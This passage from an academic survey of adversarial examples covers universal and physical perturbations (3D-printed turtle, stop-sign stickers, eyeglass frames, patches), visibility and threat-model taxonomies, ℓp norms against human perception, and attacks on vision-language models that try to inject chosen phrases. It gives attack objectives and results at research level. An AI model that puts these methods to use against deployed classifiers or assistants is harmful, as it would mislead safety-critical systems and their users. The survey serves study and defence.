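Athalye and colleagues tested the method on the network InceptionV3 with randomly chosen target labels. For 1,000 flat pictures, each under 1,000 random transformations, the network gave the target label to an average of 96.4% of the views. For 200 simulated objects, made from ten shapes with 20 targets each, the average was 83.4%, and results varied much more between objects than between pictures. They also 3D-printed an altered turtle and an altered baseball and photographed each 100 times. InceptionV3 labelled the turtle "rifle" in 82% of photographs and correctly in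 2%, and the baseball "espresso" in 59% and correctly in 10%. It labelled unaltered prints of both correctly every time.

A larger set of views generally requires a larger perturbation. Athalye and colleagues note that withstanding rotations of up to 30° requires a smaller perturbation than withstanding rotation, shifting and rescaling together.

### The road-sign experiments

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, objected that simulated transformations can miss subtle physical effects. They photographed real road signs at different distances and angles and in different light, then added simulated changes such as cropping and brightness. Their objective was

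minimise λ‖M·δ‖ₚ + N(δ) + E_V[J(x + A(M·δ), t)]

V is the set of pictures of the sign. The mask M confines the perturbation to chosen areas of the sign, because an attacker can't repaint the background. N penalises colours that a printer can't reproduce. A moves and turns the perturbation to match the sign's position in each picture, so the pixel changes differ between pictures even though the sticker is the same. For the other scopes in the first table, A can leave δ unchanged.

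To decide where to place the mask, Eykholt and colleagues first ran the optimisation over the whole sign with an ℓ1 penalty, which concentrates the changes in the most sensitive areas. They then placed the mask over those areas and ran the optimisation again inside it, with an ℓ2 penalty.

They tested two road-sign classifiers that they had built themselves, LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN, with accuracies of 91% and 95.7% on ordinary test pictures. In the stationary tests, the camera stood at a range of distances and angles. In the drive-by tests, they filmed from a car as it approached the sign and classified frames from the video. Success meant the label the attacker had chosen, for instance a speed limit of 45 for a stop sign:

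| Perturbation | Classifier | Stationary tests | Drive-by frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed poster covering the sign | LISA-CNN | 100% | 100% |
| Black and white stickers | LISA-CNN | 100% | 84.8% |
| Black and white stickers | GTSRB-CNN | 80% | 87.5% |

A later review, *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), describes the altered sign as effective "from any distance and viewpoint". The table doesn't support this, since the stickers failed in about one frame in seven on LISA-CNN and one in eight on GTSRB-CNN. The experimenters also tested only some distances and angles.

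### Why "individual" is a poor label for these attacks

Eykholt and colleagues designed their stickers for one stop sign, so a survey with only two values for scope could classify them as "individual". The survey would give the same label to a perturbation that works on one frame of the sign and fails on the next. These attacks need different defences. A car that classifies ten frames and takes the most common answer may well withstand the perturbation made for one frame, but if stickers fool it in 85% of frames, the vote will usually be wrong.

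"Universal" doesn't fit much better. *CD-UAP* lists work by Athalye and colleagues among the image-agnostic attacks, alongside the toaster patch, but the turtle's colouring works only on that turtle, while the patch works in scenes with many different objects. "Individual" would fit only if we counted objects instead of pictures, but the classifier's inputs are pictures, and the label would still omit the range of views. Counting objects also doesn't work for *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019), in which the attacker puts a dotted sticker on the camera and leaves the object alone. Stating S directly, as in "one stop sign, from these distances and angles", is more informative.

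### Other models, tasks and prompts

Scope concerns the inputs, with the model held fixed. Whether a perturbation also fools other models is a question of transfer, and one that works on many inputs may not transfer. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reported that altered signs from Eykholt's group, which had fooled classifiers over many views, did not fool standard object detectors. A detector has to find the sign in a whole scene, whereas the attacked classifiers received a cropped sign. Eykholt and colleagues replied that they had attacked only classifiers and had since extended their method to the detector YOLO.

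For a model that takes text as well as pictures, the prompt can vary too. With F as the set of models and Q as the set of prompts or tasks, the objective becomes

minimise E_{S,F,Q}[J_f(x + δ, q, t)]

Here J_f is the loss of model f, q is the prompt and t is now the output the attacker wants. "Universal" can refer to any of the three sets, so a paper that uses the word should specify which.

Universal attacks also exist for text. In 2019, Wallace and colleagues introduced universal triggers, short sequences of words that cause errors when an attacker adds them to almost any input. *LAMP* (Ishmam, Sarker and colleagues, 2026) cites that work as part of a wide literature on text and describes universal perturbations for models that combine pictures and text as less studied.

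Recent work on such vision-language models does recognise a scope between one input and all inputs. Zhang, Bai and Huang (2026), in *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, divide perturbations into sample-wise, class-wise and universal ones. They consider sample-wise and class-wise perturbations generally more effective, but an attacker has to compute them again for each new sample or class. These three categories still don't cover snowy roads or the turtle.

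Their own attack adds one perturbation to every picture, with an ℓ∞ budget of 12/255, and replaces one word in every text. The main test required a model to find the matching caption for a picture. An attack computed on the model ALBEF succeeded in 91.8% of cases on that model, 65.1% on TCL and 41.0% on one version of CLIP. All three tests used the same picture collection, so the drop reflects how well the attack transfers between models, not its scope over inputs. The word replacement also contributes a lot. An attack computed on CLIP succeeded on ALBEF in 41.0% of cases, but in only 20.3% without the word replacement and 22.7% without the image perturbation.

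Zhang, Bai and Huang also tried the attack on other tasks. Perturbations computed for caption matching on ALBEF lowered ALBEF's score at locating described objects from 51.2 to 31.6, and lowered the captioning score of another model, BLIP, from 131.4 to 108.2. Both tests used new pictures and the captioning test also used a new model, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the task.

Ishmam and colleagues consider models that receive several pictures at once. Their attacker can alter only some of the pictures and doesn't know how many others there will be or what order they will be in. They therefore train a fixed number of perturbations to work in any position and to draw the model's attention away from the unaltered pictures. Here S has to include the accompanying pictures and their order.

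### A changed answer and the chosen answer

Success is also harder to count when a model writes text. A vision-language model's answer can change in many ways, nearly all of them useless to an attacker who wants a particular phrase. In *VisInject*, Liu and Lao (2026) compared how often the answer changed with how often it contained the phrase the attacker wanted.

They started from an existing attack in which "universal" means that one artificial picture works whichever of 60 questions the user asks. This is scope over prompts. A second existing method turned the artificial picture into noise that an attacker can add to any photograph, which extends the scope to pictures, though Liu and Lao tested only seven. The ℓ∞ budget was 16/255. With seven target phrases, three sets of models for computing the attack and 15 questions, they collected 6,615 pairs of answers from four small open models.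 Each pair compares the answers to the original and the altered picture:

| Event | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Wording changed noticeably, by a text-matching program | 66.4% |
| Answer changed substantially, by an AI judge | 46.6% |
| Answer contained anything related to the chosen phrase | 0.756% |
| Answer contained the chosen phrase, exactly or nearly so | 0.030% |

The last two rows correspond to 50 answers and two answers. A paper that counts every changed answer could report a success rate of 66.4% for this attack, and one that requires the chosen phrase would report 0.030%.

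The results behind the 66.4% average also differed sharply between models. BLIP-2, which supplied a third of the pairs, never changed its answer. The other three models changed theirs in 99.5% of pairs, and 1.1% of their answers contained something related to the target. Many of the changes were small. For one model, the program counted every answer as changed, but the judge rated only 56.2% as substantially changed. The judge was a language model. Liu and Lao checked it against labels from another language model, although they call the second one a "human labeller".

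The low rates for the chosen phrase don't generalize to every universal attack. Liu and Lao suspect that converting the artificial picture to noise erases much of the phrase, so an attack without that step might deliver it more often. They contrast their result with published success rates of 60% to 80%, but many of those rates count answers that break a model's safety rules, whether or not they contain a fixed phrase. The experiment therefore can't show how far the published rates would fall under a stricter count.

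## What do the visibility categories cover?

A universal perturbation can be a faint texture or a bright sticker, so its scope doesn't tell us whether people will notice it. Machado and colleagues divide visibility into six categories:

- Optimal perturbations are imperceptible to people but fool the model, usually with high confidence.
- Indistinguishable perturbations are also imperceptible, but they don't fool the model.
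- Visible perturbations fool the model, but people can spot them easily.
- Physical perturbations sit on real objects instead of in the digital image.
- Fooling images contain nothing that a person can recognise, yet the model assigns them to one of its classes.
- Noise is corruption without malicious intent, such as Gaussian noise, which changes each pixel value by a random amount.

The pattern on the panda belongs to the "optimal" category, a term Machado and colleagues take from Cao and Gong. The term does not mean that the perturbation has been minimised, so an optimal perturbation need not be "optimized" in Yuan and colleagues' sense.

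Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' universal perturbation for GoogLeNet is an example of an indistinguishable perturbation. On about a fifth of the pictures, it is about as faint as on the rest but does not change the label. The same δ is thus optimal on some pictures and indistinguishable on others.

### Visible patches

Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018), in *LaVAN*, allowed their noise to be conspicuous but confined it to about 2% of the picture, away from the main object. The altered picture is

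x' = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ δ

The mask m is 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies element by element, so the patch replaces the pixels beneath it. Here δ holds the patch's own pixel values, not a difference from x. At each step, the attack raises the logit of the chosen label and lowers the logit of the label that currently scores highest.

Karmon and colleagues attacked the network Inception v3 with patches of 42 by 42 pixels in pictures of 299 by 299. They optimised some patches for one picture and one position near a corner. They optimised others over 100 pictures and random positions, then tested them in the bottom right corner of 100 new pictures. "Unrestricted" patches could contain values outside the valid pixel range:

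| Patch | Chosen label, at least 90% confidence | Chosen label in first place | Any wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| One picture and position, unrestricted | 79% | 91% | 98% |
| Any picture, unrestricted | 43% | 89% | 100% |
| Any picture, valid pixel values | 28.3% | 74.1% | 78.9% |

No ordinary image file can store the unrestricted values, so only the last row describes an attack on a real picture. When Karmon and colleagues shifted a patch made for a single picture by one pixel, the network returned to the original label with high confidence. Unrestricted patches made to work on any picture were much less sensitive to position, and removed the original label in 97% of the positions tested.

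Brown and colleagues' toaster patches had to be larger. According to Karmon and colleagues' reading of the results, a patch made with full knowledge of the network had to cover about 10% of the picture to succeed about 90% of the time. Disguising the patch to make it less conspicuous raised the area needed for a similar result to about 35%. As a control, Brown and colleagues also pasted in a picture of a real toaster, which fooled the networks far less often than the patch did.

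Brown and colleagues think the patch works because it is much more salient to the network than any real object. Karmon and colleagues questioned this after an experiment with their own patches. They adjusted all the pixels in several patched pictures by gradient steps until the network gave the original label again. Many of the changes fell outside the patch, and in some pictures the patch hardly changed. These are only a few examples, and the easiest way to correct an error may not reveal its cause. But they suggest that a patch can be conspicuous to people even when the network's answer is more sensitive to other parts of the picture.

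A perturbation confined to a small area isn't necessarily visible. *Localizing Adversarial Attacks To Produces More Imperceptible Noise* (2025) also uses a mask, but adds faint noise inside it instead of replacing the pixels. The mask is meant to make the perturbation harder to see.

### Eyeglass frames and unrecognisable images

In *Accessorize to a crime* (2016), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues attacked face recognition with printed eyeglass frames that let the wearer either avoid recognition or pass for another person. Most of the work assumed full knowledge of the recognition system, though they also demonstrated black-box attacks. The group's follow-up paper, *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (2018), explains that the attacker can't edit the image, only the objects that appear in it, so the optimisation had to produce frames that an ordinary printer could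 reproduce. Brown and colleagues add that each pair of frames was made for one attacker's face and a fixed orientation.

In Machado and colleagues' list, the eyeglass frames are physical perturbations. That category doesn't indicate that the frames are visible to everyone or that they look like ordinary glasses.

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune introduced fooling images in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014). They used evolutionary algorithms or gradient ascent to search for images that a network would label with high confidence, whatever the images looked like to people. Networks trained on ImageNet or handwritten digits assigned labels with 99.99% confidence to images that people couldn't recognise, such as static labelled "lion".

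Fooling images fit the definition of an adversarial perturbation poorly, because an image of static has no recognisable original and no correct label among the network's classes. Machado and colleagues still describe fooling images as the result of perturbations that corrupt a picture, whereas Nguyen and colleagues looked for images that the network would label with confidence.

### Separate questions

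The six categories are based on several different criteria. "Optimal" and "indistinguishable" perturbations look the same to a person and differ only in whether the model makes an error. "Physical" describes where the perturbation is, and "noise" mostly describes why it is there. Blur is a visible perturbation if an attacker adds it to get a picture past a filter, but it is noise if it comes from a shaky camera. Random noise can also be an attack. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues point out in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) that an attacker who keeps adding random noise to the background of a picture will eventually succeed.

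If each question gets its own column, the cases look like this:

| Case | Category | Do people notice it? | Does it fool the model? | Medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern on the panda | Optimal | No | Yes | Digital |
| Universal perturbation on a picture that keeps its label | Indistinguishable | Hardly | No | Digital |
| LaVAN patch made for one picture, in its intended position | Visible | Yes | Usually | Digital |
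| The same patch, one pixel away | Unclear | Yes | No | Digital |
| Printed toaster sticker | Visible and physical | Yes | Yes | Physical |
| Printed eyeglass frames | Physical | Yes, as glasses | Yes | Physical |
| 3D-printed turtle | Optimal or physical | Designed to be subtle | In 82% of photographs | Physical |
| Static labelled "lion" | Fooling image | Yes | Yes | Digital |
| Random noise as faint as the panda pattern | Noise | No | Rarely | Digital |

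The misplaced patch has no clear category. It is visible, but Machado and colleagues' visible category includes only perturbations that fool the model. They extend "noise" to "non-optimal" corruptions, which might include failed attacks, but they also contrast noise with malicious perturbations.

Other cases fit two categories. The toaster sticker is both visible and physical. The turtle is a physical object with a subtle change to its colouring, but Machado and colleagues list the method behind it as optimal, while they list the method behind the stop-sign stickers as physical. Using separate columns for visibility and for whether the perturbation is physical avoids having to choose. *FACESEC*, a framework for testing face recognition systems, similarly treats the difference between altered pixels and worn accessories as one dimension, separate from the attacker's knowledge, goal and scope.

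The column on noticing is still too simple, because a person can notice an object without suspecting an attack. For example, guards will see a pair of glasses but may not find them suspicious. With static, there is also the question of whether people can still recognise what the picture shows, as they can in the panda, turtle and LaVAN patch examples.

### Hidden from whom?

Assion and colleagues, in *The Attack Generator*, start from the observer. They name four types of imperceptibility, and an attacker may want several at once:

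| Type | Who or what should miss the attack | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| ℓp-based | A person looking at the input | The change is small in some ℓp norm |
| Attention-based | A person looking at the input | The change is unremarkable by another measure of similarity |
| Output | A person reading the model's output | The wrong answer is plausible |
| Detector | Software that looks for attacks | The input, output and internal activity appear normal |

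A small rotation is an example of the attention-based type, because it can change many pixel values considerably while a viewer may see nothing unusual in it. Assion and colleagues also tried an attack that moves pixels instead of changing their colours. A penalty keeps neighbouring pixels moving together, so the picture bends smoothly instead of breaking up. In a street scene, the attack removed the pedestrians from the model's output, though the researchers showed only sample results.

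The output type matters most for models with detailed outputs. A segmentation model in a car, for example, assigns every pixel a label such as "road" or "pedestrian". An attacker could make the model always return the same empty street, but anyone watching the output would become suspicious when the car turned a corner and the street didn't change. Metzen and colleagues' attack, which Assion and colleagues analyse, can instead remove only the pedestrians. It gives each pedestrian pixel the label of the nearest non-pedestrian pixel and leaves the rest of the scene unchanged. This makes the error hard to spot in the output, even if the perturbation is visible in the input.

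Detector imperceptibility has no natural size, because a detector that outputs only yes or no can't double its output when the perturbation doubles. Assion and colleagues therefore don't require a measure of imperceptibility to be a norm. Perturbations can often evade detectors. Vassilev and colleagues report that Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples.

Asking who should fail to notice an attack separates whether it is hidden from whether it succeeds. Assion and colleagues list digital or physical access under the attacker's capabilities, but their scheme assumes that a perturbation should be imperceptible or at least inconspicuous. A bright patch isn't hidden from a viewer under either of the first two types, but it doesn't need to be if nobody checks the picture.

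### What may the attacker submit?

Gilmer and colleagues drop that premise. They ask which inputs an attacker could use in a real situation, and distinguish five rules. Under the first two in the table, the attacker has to start from an input that someone else has chosen:

| Rule | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | The given input, with changes that no person can detect | None found |
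| Content-preserving perturbation | The given input, with any changes that keep its content | A pirated broadcast |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that looks like a real input to a person | A disguise at a guarded entrance |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries a certain content or function | Spam, or malware that still works |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | A fake face shown to a stolen phone |

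Gilmer and colleagues use "indistinguishable" to mean only that people can't tell the altered input from the original, while Machado and colleagues use it in a sense that implies the attack fails.

The pirated broadcast shows why the rules differ. Someone streams a pay-per-view boxing match to people who haven't paid, and an automated system looks for copies of the original. The pirate can crop the picture, add a large border or film a television screen. Viewers notice these changes immediately but accept them because they want to see the fight, so the pirate doesn't have to hide the perturbation from them as long as the match stays watchable.

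In other cases, the person who sees the perturbed input is an opponent or neutral. A guard at an entrance is an opponent, so a disguise must not look like a disguise. When an attacker posts intimate pictures of someone to harass them, the viewers are neutral. The pictures must still show the victim clearly, but the changes can be visible.

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service where an attacker would need an indistinguishable perturbation, and by July 2018 they had found no compelling example. A less noticeable attack can still be useful, because it may go undetected for longer or be easier to deny. But an attacker who can't make an invisible change can usually try a visible one or start from a different input.

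They also examined the examples that other papers use as motivation. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign with a bag or knock it down, which requires no knowledge of machine learning. For the eyeglass frames, they considered an attacker who has to pass for a particular person at a checkpoint. If a guard is there, a good prosthetic mask is better than the glasses, because it may fool the guard as well as the software. These arguments show that an attacker would probably choose something easier, even if the attacks work.

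An attacker may not need a perturbation. In what Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, the attacker submits unaltered pictures until the model gets one wrong. Since δ = 0, there is no perturbation to notice. A defence that lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures, as those in Bunzel's comparison did on average, makes this attack easier.

Gilmer and colleagues attacked a handwritten-digit classifier under the content-preserving rule, which lets an attacker change anything except the content. The network had been trained to withstand ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 0.3, and at the time nobody had broken this defence within that limit. The researchers' attack changed the background freely but left the strokes of each digit and the nearby pixels alone. People could still read the digits, but the network's robust accuracy fell to 0%. A simpler attack, which drew a line across the digit at a random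 angle, typically needed only about six attempts to cause an error. The network's designers had never claimed that it could resist such large changes, but the result shows that resistance to small perturbations gives little protection under the content-preserving rule.

### Real attacks

The attacks that Vassilev and colleagues collected for NIST in 2025 also relied on simple, visible changes. In one case, Apruzzese and colleagues studied a commercial detector for phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. They found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, and none of the examples came from an optimisation method like those in the research literature.

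The identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks in the second half of 2020, many of them intended to claim unemployment benefits. People wore masks, used deepfakes or showed pictures and videos of somebody else. Showing another person's photograph fits easily under Gilmer and colleagues' rules as an input that looks real, though it isn't a perturbation in the usual sense because the attacker hasn't altered an original.

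Neither case shows how common optimised attacks are. ID.me's figure counts only attempts that the company caught, and successful ones may look different. The phishing sample contains only pages that the detector classified with low confidence, so it excludes any optimised attack that produced a wrong answer with high confidence.

### Small perturbations as a test of models

In the same paper, Gilmer and colleagues also present a case for studying small perturbations anyway, partly as the view of one co-author, Ian Goodfellow. The reasons are convenience and basic research. An evaluator needs the correct labels for altered pictures to score a model on them. If a picture shows a panda, every picture within a small enough distance of it also shows a panda, so a program can label any number of them without asking a person. Beyond that distance, automatic labelling becomes unreliable.

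Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy intended ℓp perturbations as a toy problem and hoped that solving it would help with harder ones. According to Gilmer and colleagues, that hasn't happened. The best defences mostly optimise for the chosen norm and don't seem to protect against other attacks, which fits the weak ℓ1 results of the ℓ∞-trained network in Maini and colleagues' experiment. Goodfellow replies that small perturbations can still reveal how deep networks work and where they fail, and that this may improve security later. Gilmer and colleagues accept research for that purpose, as long as papers don't present invisibility as a security requirement without a realistic attacker.

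Goodfellow also disagrees with the idea that ordinary test error is the best guide to security. FGSM finds errors in a tiny part of the input space, but an attacker can find them quickly and repeat them reliably. He suggests weighing accuracy with and without an attacker by how often each situation occurs. If a share q of the inputs comes from attackers, a model's expected accuracy is

(1 − q) · accuracy on unaltered inputs + q · accuracy under attack

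In an example that Gilmer and colleagues reproduce from Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, one defended network beats an undefended one only if q is at least 7.1%. A second defended network, trained with PGD, is never the best of the three.

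## Do ℓp norms agree with what people see?

The case for studying small perturbations assumes that any picture close enough to a picture of a panda also shows a panda. "Close" usually means that the perturbation has a small ℓp norm, and many papers also assume that nobody will notice such a perturbation. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (Sen, Zhu et al., 2019) surveyed 32 papers, 27 of which used ℓp norms in their attacks. About a fifth of the 27 assumed without evidence that norms match human perception, and half used norms because other papers did.

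It helps to separate three claims:

- If the norm is small, people don't notice the change.
- If the norm is small, the true label stays the same.
- If the norm is large, people notice the change.

An experimenter has to ask people whether two pictures differ to test whether they notice a change, and what a picture shows to test whether its label has changed. People can see specks all over a 7 and still call it a 7, so an unchanged label doesn't prove that nobody noticed the change. But if people read an altered 3 as a 5, they would also see that it differs from the original.

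### Large norms that people overlook

A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels might have a black left half and a white right half. Shifting it one pixel to the right and filling the empty column with black changes 32 pixels, or 96 colour values, from white to black. On the 0–1 scale, this change has an ℓ1 size of 96, an ℓ2 size of about 9.8 and an ℓ∞ size of 1. Common budgets for such pictures are 12, 0.5 and 8/255, so the shift exceeds them by factors of 8, about 20 and about 32. If the picture had vertical black and white stripes one pixel wide, the same shift would reverse every value and reach the largest possible ℓ2 size, about 55.4.

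A picture shifted by one pixel looks almost the same to a viewer. The norm compares each value with the one previously in the same position, and does not account for the old value now being one pixel away.

Photographs can also look much the same after a change with a large ℓp norm. *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) measures the changes in two pictures, one of a dog and one of a horse, that another group had slightly rotated and shifted. A network labelled the dog a cat and the horse a truck, though both pictures still looked like the originals. In each picture, at least 3,010 of the 3,072 values had changed, and the change had an ℓ2 norm of at least 15.83 and an ℓ∞ norm of at least 0.87. Defences built around a norm don't cover such changes. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019)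 notes that models hardened against ℓ∞ perturbations remain vulnerable to small rotations and shifts.

People can also miss a perturbation with a large ℓ∞ norm when it covers almost no area. In an experiment by Sen and colleagues, many participants saw no difference when the red value of one pixel changed by 128 on the 0–255 scale, sixteen times the usual ℓ∞ limit for CIFAR-10.

### The point at which people notice

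The same experiment measured how strong a perturbation must be before people notice it. Sen and colleagues hired 68 people through an online marketplace and kept the data of the 42 who passed four attention checks. Each participant saw 299-by-299-pixel photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat, and pressed a key to strengthen a perturbation step by step until the picture looked just noticeably different from the original, which they could view again at any time. Each photograph had ten kinds of perturbation. Two came from FGSM and PGD attacks, and the other eight changed chosen pixels by equal amounts.

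If people judged changes by some ℓp norm, all just noticeable versions of one photograph would have the same size in that norm. The median sizes, on the 0–255 scale, were far apart:

| Photograph and norm | Perturbation | Median size when just noticeable |
|---|---|---|
| Panda, ℓ1 | FGSM pattern | 1,068,581 |
| Panda, ℓ1 | 96 scattered pixels | 8,928 |
| Macaw, ℓ2 | PGD pattern | 1,049 |
| Macaw, ℓ2 | Every value changed equally | 4,402 |
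| Cat, ℓ∞ | Rectangle of 8 by 12 pixels | 35 |
| Cat, ℓ∞ | Square of 101 by 101 pixels | 12 |

Some other value of p might still have worked, so Sen and colleagues designed a comparison that covers every p at once. If a perturbation changes 288 values by the same amount a, its size is

‖δ‖ₚ = a · 288^(1/p)

Two such perturbations have the same size only if a is the same, whatever p is. On the cat, participants noticed changes to 288 scattered red values when a reached a median of 62, but noticed them at 37 when the values were around the eyes. On the panda, they noticed changes to 288 scattered red values at 57.5, but noticed them at 31 when the 288 changes covered all three colours of 96 pixels. An ℓp norm ignores both where a change is and which colours it combines, so no choice of p can account for these differences.

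The ℓ3 norm came closest to matching what people see, though only roughly. Its values varied least across the just noticeable pictures, and it did better than several alternatives, including a perceptual metric. That ranking is tentative because it rests on only three photographs. Other studies also found mismatches between norms and human perception. *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) asked twenty participants to rank altered pictures by similarity to an original. They largely agreed with one another but not with the ranking by ℓ1. In *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* (2019), Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues collected a database of human ratings because they believed ℓp norms don't correlate with human judgement.

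In Sen and colleagues' experiment, the median ℓ1 size for FGSM averages about 4 steps per value over the panda picture's 268,203 values, which is the standard ImageNet budget of 4/255. So about half the participants could see the pattern at or below that budget. A small norm therefore doesn't guarantee that a careful observer will miss the change. But the participants were looking for a change and had the original for comparison, so this experiment can't show how often a casual viewer who sees only the altered picture would notice it.

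### Effects on people

Other studies have tested whether perturbations made for networks also affect human judgements. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) gave each of ten networks an extra layer that blurs the picture much as the eye does, then attacked all ten at once. They showed the resulting images to 38 people for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by high-contrast patterns that cut off further processing. Participants then chose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog".

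Elsayed and colleagues set the ℓ∞ budget at 32/255 so that the perturbation would be noticeable on the screen. Any visible pattern could cause mistakes by making a picture harder to read, so they also showed each picture with its perturbation flipped upside down. The flipped perturbation has the same norm but hardly affects networks. In the cat and dog sessions, 22 of the 35 participants were less accurate with the original perturbation than with the flipped one. The same was true of 16 of 24 participants for spiders and snakes, and 23 of 32 for broccoli and cabbage.

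In another test, participants had to choose between two wrong answers. For example, they might see an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". With the budget of 40/255 used in this test, they chose the attacker's label more often than chance in all three groups of pictures, so the perturbation did more than blur the picture. But people who had enough time generally still recognised what the altered pictures showed, so the experiment measures mistakes people make in a hurry rather than changes to the correct label.

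Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, removed the time limit and used smaller budgets, from 2/255 to 16/255. Their first experiment has the same design and participant numbers as Elsayed and colleagues' and probably uses the same data, so it shouldn't count as a replication. In three further experiments, with 389, 396 and 389 participants, people saw two versions of one picture and chose the one that looked more like, say, a cat. In one of these, each version was perturbed towards a different object that the picture didn't show, such as an elephant or a clock.

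People were slightly more likely than chance to choose the version that the network favoured. The 95% confidence interval for this bias was 3 to 5 points in one experiment and 5 to 7 points in the other two. The bias grew with the perturbation budget.

If "imperceptible" means having no effect on human vision, these experiments are evidence against calling the perturbations imperceptible, even when the changes are much smaller than those in the brief-viewing study. The experiments leave open whether people notice the perturbations, because participants had to choose one of the two versions and could do so without being aware of any difference. Participants also didn't mislabel anything, since neither answer contradicted what the picture showed. Elsayed and colleagues point out that the definition of an adversarial example doesn't require it to be imperceptible. If it did, nobody could make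 one for people, because a picture that changes a person's answer must also change what that person perceives.

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, asked people to guess how a neural network had classified images. In one experiment, 200 participants saw 48 fooling images, each with the network's label and a random alternative. They picked the network's label 74% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. In another, 200 participants saw digits altered by an attack and guessed which wrong label the network had given each one. In that experiment, 89% of participants scored above chance.

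*The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015) reports an earlier experiment on the same kind of digits, in which 349 people identified original and altered digits. Below a certain amount of distortion, they read the altered digits about as well as the originals. According to Zhou and Firestone, the researchers concluded that people could not perceive the perturbation. But participants in the later study could use the perturbation to guess the network's error, so people evidently can see the alteration and read the digit correctly.

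Researchers dispute how much people and networks agree. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, a reply to Zhou and Firestone, found that agreement was weak, varied a lot between participants and images, and fell almost to chance after controls for the choice of images and answers. Some participants seem to have made educated guesses from superficial features such as colour. Whichever side is right, asking people to guess a machine's label for an image they know is odd does not test whether they would have noticed the perturbation.

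### Changed labels within the budget

Evaluators who use a norm mostly need the second claim, that small perturbations don't change the true label. Sharif and colleagues tested it with 399 online participants, who each labelled 25 pictures. One group saw unaltered pictures, another saw pictures from an attack on a network, and a third saw pictures altered to mislead both the network and people. For the digits in the third group, a researcher redrew parts of each digit by hand, trying to change as few pixels as possible. For the CIFAR-10 photographs, a program altered some pictures to keep as much of the original's structure as possible and others to keep as little as possible, with the same norm for both.

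The table shows how often participants chose the correct label out of ten:

| Perturbation size | Unaltered | Attack on the network | Altered to mislead people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0, just under 5% of pixels on average (digits) | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| ℓ2, 6 (photographs) | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| ℓ∞, 0.1 (photographs) | 91% | 79% | 36% |

Perturbations of about the same size can thus preserve the label or change it. The experiment doesn't show that ordinary attacks change labels, and Sharif and colleagues warn against reading it that way. They also used large perturbations on photographs. Their ℓ2 size of 6 is twelve times the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5, and their ℓ∞ size of 0.1 is about three times 8/255. They concede that smaller thresholds might make it impossible to mislead people.

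#### Digits that change while the answer stays the same

Robust accuracy rewards a network for giving the original label to every picture within the budget. If one of those pictures now shows something else, the original label is wrong and the network earns credit for a mistake. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, call this an invariance adversarial example:

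C(x') = C(x) and ‖x' − x‖ₚ ≤ ε, but people give x and x' different labels

To make such examples from handwritten digits, their program finds the closest training picture of a different digit, after small rotations and shifts, and changes the original towards it. They also altered 50 digits by hand for each norm. A budget of 0.4 on the 0–1 scale is large enough for an attacker to fade a white stroke to 0.6 and draw a new one at 0.4 on a black background.

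Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. An attack succeeded if at least 70% of the people who labelled a digit agreed on the same new label:

| Budget or size | Made by | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0, about 26 pixels on average | Program | 55% |
| ℓ∞, 0.3 | Program | 21% |
| ℓ∞, 0.3 | Hand | 26% |
| ℓ∞, 0.4 | Program | 37% |
| ℓ∞, 0.4 | Hand | 88% |

When perturbations changed which digit people saw, defended networks did worse than an undefended one. With a budget of 0.3, the undefended network gave the new label 33% of the time, while a network trained with PGD for that budget never did. There were few such digits, but the pattern was the same for the other defences and budgets.

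The most striking case is a network whose designers had proved that it gives the original label to at least 87% of test digits under any ℓ∞ perturbation of up to 0.4. On the 100 digits that the program altered within that limit, the network gave the original label 96% of the time. But it agreed with people on only 63% of them (60% according to the paper's introduction), and on 12% of those altered by hand. The proof is correct, but the assumption that the original label is still the right one is not.

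Handwritten digits are an extreme case, because the limits of 0.3 and 0.4 are about ten times the usual limit for photographs. Tramèr and colleagues chose digits because no other image dataset had strongly robust networks at the time. They also give an ImageNet example in which an ℓ2 perturbation of size 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise of the same size leaves the goldfinch looking unchanged.

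#### People under the CIFAR-10 budget

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) tested the network they had trained, which leads the RobustBench ranking. It correctly classified 73.71% of 10,000 test pictures when AutoAttack altered them within the standard budget of 8/255. Three members of the research team and GPT-4, a model that accepts pictures and text, each labelled the altered versions of the 2,629 pictures that the network got wrong.

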